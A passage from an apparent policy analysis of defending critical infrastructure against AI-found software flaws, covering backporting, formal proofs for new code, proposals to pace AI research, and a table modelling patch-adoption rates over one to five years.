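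Backporting, or adding a fix to an older version of the software, matters a great deal for organisations that update late. A hospital often leaves a flaw open because the fix exists only in a new version that could break something else. If the fix comes for the version it already runs, the hospital has much less to test. A proven routine could reach it the same way, provided the routine keeps the old interface. However, 400 flaws so far is a modest result for that many engineers, and Lightwell sells to large companies. Universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations got free access to part of it in August, but most clinics and water plants are still left out.

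The closest thing to a programme for late updaters is a pilot that OpenAI runs with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat warnings among thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, schools and public hospitals. The pilot combines access to the models with training and hands-on help. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group. After recent attacks on American water systems, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. OpenAI says teams found and fixed flaws without interrupting the water supply. That is the most encouraging case for late updaters, though it happened after an attack had made the work urgent.

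IFP would go further with Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to find and patch open-source flaws and provide free AI tools to critical infrastructure. Three years is realistic for such a project, but the shorter AI forecasts allow less time than that.

### Writing proofs along with new code

A company that writes new software with AI agents can ask them for the code together with a specification and a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker then runs every time somebody changes the program, as tests do now. This removes most of the release delay, because the first version users install is already verified, and there is no old component to replace or outside maintainer to persuade.

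Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research towards this. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with £59 million and a plan by its first director, David Dalrymple, to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their effects in the physical world. In May 2026 ARIA published a second version of the programme's thesis, in which Ammann starts with software, where checking has fallen behind what AI agents write, and expects the same gap to open up in science, engineering and decision-making.

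The change of emphasis seems sensible, because tools for proving software correct can be useful soon, whereas guarantees about the physical world face Dickson's objection that nobody can write the specification. The best evidence that the software part is achievable comes from proofs done outside the programme, at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. But those teams had experts to read the specifications. An ordinary company building a booking system has no published standard to copy and nobody on staff who reads Lean, so its agents would often write both the specification and the code, and could repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

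Proofs for new code also do nothing for old code until someone replaces it. Suppose organisations replace 15% of the software they run each year, and half of the replacements are proven. Then the proven share is

$$0.5\,(1-0.85^{t})$$

after $t$ years, which gives about 8% after one year, 19% after three and 28% after five. Hospitals and water plants probably replace their systems more slowly than that. AI could also speed up the replacement, since it makes rewriting old programs cheaper. Anthropic lists moving old codebases to memory-safe languages among the uses of Mythos Preview.

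Proof tools might also speed up AI laboratories' own research. They give laboratories a reliable reward for training, and they might ease the code-review bottleneck at companies like Anthropic if a proof could replace part of that review. A laboratory would benefit months before a water plant did. Laboratories can pay for the tools anyway, so this isn't a reason to leave them unbuilt, but a public funder could reduce the problem by spending more on specifications for infrastructure software and on getting finished proofs adopted.

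### Slowing or redirecting AI research

The remaining proposal would give defenders more time by managing the speed of AI development, without shortening their delay. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international cooperation. Altman, Amodei and other industry leaders have expressed some support for managing the speed of development.

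IFP found "pacing" too vague to evaluate and offered a definition. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff away from that work. They would go either into spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or into making further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defences. IFP doesn't think current automation justifies doing this yet. It wants the government to prepare, and it sets five conditions for any step taken now:

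- It should target only work that could cause serious, irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, if the danger never comes.
- It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulator that someone is likely to abuse.

This answers the five-step argument more directly than the other proposals do, because it challenges the claim that the danger arrives first. In IFP's view, the better protected the infrastructure is, the more capable AI can become before anyone needs to slow down.

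Slowing the research would also delay whatever good it would have done, such as new medicines, as IFP concedes. Enforcement is a harder problem. If only American companies slow down, Chinese competitors gain on them, and an agreement between countries requires a way to check that each side is complying. IFP calls such checks "AI verification", which is unrelated to proving software correct. They include metering a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work its chips are doing. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on this, and none of the methods is ready. Without them, governments would have to carry out intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres.

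Another objection to a slowdown is that pausing the leading laboratories doesn't stop others from reaching the level those laboratories have already shown. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy something like Mythos widely by the end of 2026, and a pause now would delay this only to the extent that they learn from the leading laboratories' newer models. So a slowdown gives hospitals more time to prepare for the next jump in hacking ability, but very little extra time to prepare for the spread of abilities that leading models already have.

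Redirecting resources may also fail to give defenders what they lack. Defenders already have more AI-found flaws than they can handle, so extra computing power would mostly add to the backlog. Researchers working in person with utilities and maintainers would help more, though few people at AI companies know how a water plant works.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe political opposition from investors such as Marc Andreessen and from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. These opponents dismiss most of the risks as hypothetical, though Sacks has accepted that the cyber risk from Mythos is more real than the rest. Critics of licensing worry that officials would use unclear rules and that good relations with the White House would count for more than safety. The June ban supports that worry, and it took tools away from defenders along with everyone else. Leicht and Phillips-Robins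 disagree with Sacks. They think that unless the government builds up expertise now, its only response will be sudden bans when the next model alarms officials.

### One, three and five years

The delay model allows a rough comparison of most of these proposals. The table starts from the slower case, in which the first release comes after 8 months and the number of machines still on the old version halves every 12 months. Each row changes one number, and the size of the change is a guess at what the proposal might achieve.

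| Change | Proven version after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 80% | 95% |
| Early access lets work start 3 months sooner | 33% | 83% | 96% |
| Paid maintainers and vendors release in 3 months, not 6 | 33% | 83% | 96% |
| Help for late updaters cuts the 12 months to 6 | 37% | 96% | over 99% |
| Shared component with one operator, at Mozilla's pace | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
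| A slowdown gives 6 more months | 44% | 86% | 96% |

Most machines can get a proven version within one year only if it is a shared component with a single operator, and few programs have such an operator. A browser maker or cloud company that starts now could finish a cryptographic routine or a parser in that time, but a whole hypervisor would take longer. Early access also helps defenders most in the first year, mainly through ordinary patches, which don't have to wait for a proof.

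For software that no single operator can update, helping late updaters brings the largest but least certain gain by the third year. The median time to patch has been getting longer, and nobody has shown at scale that money or engineers can halve it. Trained staff and a tested hospital tool take a year or two to be ready, so governments would have to pay for them well before the table's 96% became possible. Much of the Rust translation could also be finished by then if maintainers agree to accept it.

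The five-year figures are too optimistic in every row because the model assumes that all machines eventually update. Proofs written with new code would mostly help on that five-year timescale. Even under the generous assumptions above, they would cover only about a quarter of the software in use, but that quarter would include much of what AI agents had written in the meantime. A six-month slowdown makes almost no difference after five years. It mainly helps in the first two years, when governments are least likely to have an agreement they can verify.
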